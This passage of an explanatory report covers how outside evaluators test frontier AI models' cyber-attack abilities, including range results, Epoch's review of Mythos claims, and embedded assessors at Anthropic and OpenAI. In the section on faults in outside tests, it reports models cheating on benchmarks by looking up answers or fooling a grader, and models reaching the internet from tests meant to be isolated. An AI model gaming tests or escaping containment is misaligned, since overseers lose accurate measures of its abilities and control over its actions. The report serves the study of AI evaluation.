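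The conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start. Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring ability, but the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released model. The absence of defenders and the extra access are more serious limits, since a real company might have noticed the intruder during those 15 hours, and a real intruder would have had to gain that access on its own. How much the extra access affected the comparison depends on whether Sol had it too.

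The result for Sol is another same-model check, and it agrees with OpenAI's verdict. OpenAI reached the opposite kind of verdict on the two newer models, rating both Critical, and the institute said its results were consistent with that. Irregular was slightly more cautious about GPT-6 Astra, finding that it could consistently exploit serious flaws in real systems but not in "fully hardened targets". The testers used different targets and may also define "hardened" differently.

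The later success also makes Sol's earlier failure better evidence about Sol's abilities. When nobody has planted a route into a network, a model may fail because no route exists. The Astra models' success showed that this network could be breached, at least with the extra access.

The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol soon became a much poorer guide to what OpenAI's models could do. METR dates its report on Sol to June 26, 2026, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which rated that model Critical, appeared in September. The reassurance that OpenAI's strongest model was below Critical therefore lasted about three months. The institute's tests were also overtaken quickly. A model first finished The Last Ones in April, and by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten a much harder replacement range the first time it was used. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had "expected this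 range to hold for a lot longer".

A failed run accurately records what one model did with particular tools, so it stays relevant to anyone deciding whether to keep offering that model. But it soon becomes outdated for a hospital deciding how well to defend its network, because attackers can switch to a newer model. How soon depends on the test. Three months is a single interval from a year of unusually fast progress, and other capabilities may not improve at the same pace.

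### An outside reading of the claims about Mythos

Outsiders have also examined a developer's claim that its model is dangerous. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported a large improvement in finding and exploiting software flaws, and launched a project worth more than $100 million to help secure important software. Skeptics suspected that the claim was marketing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and judged the claims about finding flaws and exploiting them separately.

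For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the exact lead is uncertain, but Epoch considered the jump clear. The index mixes complete and partial successes. It includes the institute's average step counts and ExploitBench's milestones, along with benchmarks that count only finished attacks.

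Epoch also found that people had some reason to think GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. There were two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Some testers had used the early version, which was about level with GPT-5.5, so the disagreement arose partly because people were comparing different models with the same name. Scores on several benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which made it hard to recognize a better model.

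The evidence for a leap in finding flaws was weaker. Across 21 organizations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's project came with up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, allowed a fairer comparison because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model was probably about as good as an elite researcher at finding flaws, but that its predecessors had already been very good.

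A small budget can make a model look weaker than it is, which undermines claims that it is unable to do something. A sudden increase in spending can also exaggerate how much a new model improves on older ones. To find out how much of the improvement came from the model itself, testers would have to give an older model the same budget on the same code.

Epoch's review also helps interpret Irregular's results for Sol, because Irregular confirmed to Epoch that different companies' CyScenarioBench scores are comparable. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs and Sol completed 28%. The two models did about equally well on this one test, although OpenAI rated Sol below its top threshold and Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The companies' thresholds differ, so the verdicts don't contradict each other, but a reader who knew only the verdicts would have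 expected a much larger gap.

### Faults in the outside tests

Outside evaluators can get the wrong answer too. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past tests for successes that the models hadn't earned. It used an AI tool to flag suspicious runs and had people confirm them.

CAISI found that some models had solved Cybench's capture-the-flag challenges by looking up published solutions online. It found three such successes by GPT-5, one by o3, and none by the other models it checked. The three successes would add 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score if it had one attempt at each of the 40 challenges, and less if it had more attempts. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left the answer to one challenge in a file the models could read.

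Some models fooled the automatic grader. In one task from CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server hang. It flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure, since GPT-4o did disable the server but didn't show that it could exploit the flaw.

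CAISI thought successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. It warned that its tool could have missed cases. Successful cheating makes models look more capable, so it undermines comparisons between models but not claims that a model lacks an ability. The only two models that CAISI caught looking up Cybench answers were among the more capable it tested, which would exaggerate the progress from one generation to the next.

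Cutting off internet access would stop most of this, but real attackers have that access. OpenAI notes that the UK institute left it on during some range tests so that models could find their own tools. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests by outside evaluators, including some tests that Irregular had intended to isolate.

Other faults make models look weaker than they are. ExploitGym, the benchmark that gives no credit for partial progress, uses real vulnerabilities, some of which no one can turn into a full attack. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a post on the statistician's blog abstatisticalconsulting, reports that the benchmark's creators estimate only 60–70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard setup. If 65% are solvable, a model that solves 40% of all the tasks has solved about 62% of the solvable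 ones. Epoch adjusted for this in its index. Some of the 178 FrontierCyber challenges that Sol failed may also have no solution.

Outside evaluators also often have little time. In their joint 2024 report on OpenAI's o1, the American and British institutes called their findings preliminary because they had tested the model for a limited period with finite resources. An evaluator with a few days may elicit less from a model than the developer did, so its failure to find a dangerous ability may add little to the developer's own evidence.

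### What assessors inside the companies can inspect

Most outside testing depends on the developer's cooperation. METR lists 15 reports on its model evaluations, 12 of which it did in partnership with a developer. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

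By late 2026, some evaluators had access to much more than the model itself. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

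OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Giving outside assessors the full records of failed runs could resolve several complaints about partial-progress evidence. Assessors could see whether a model ran out of tokens, what a hint revealed, and how many series of runs the developer discarded. METR's first published results from high-level access to Anthropic also addressed whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the evidence concerned how much AI was accelerating the company's own research rather than partial progress.

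Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the danger from automated research was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data.

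*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the private version added to Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it emphasized that the estimate fell below two when the gap was only 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty.

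This is the clearest case of an outsider disputing a developer's conclusion about the same models. METR reviewed the developer's evidence and did not run a new test. It accepted the conclusion about risk and questioned only the one about the threshold.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning in turn. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that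 researchers at both organizations were unsure about them. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, since other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

Redaction on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Details of how a company speeds up its research are probably more valuable to competitors than details of how it supervises its agents. Records of a failed attack on a test network should fall between the two in sensitivity, since the exploits need protection but the run counts don't.

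Reviews can also change what a developer publishes. METR (2026) examined an earlier version of Anthropic's argument about automated research, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines set out in METR's updated review. To examine the argument, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.
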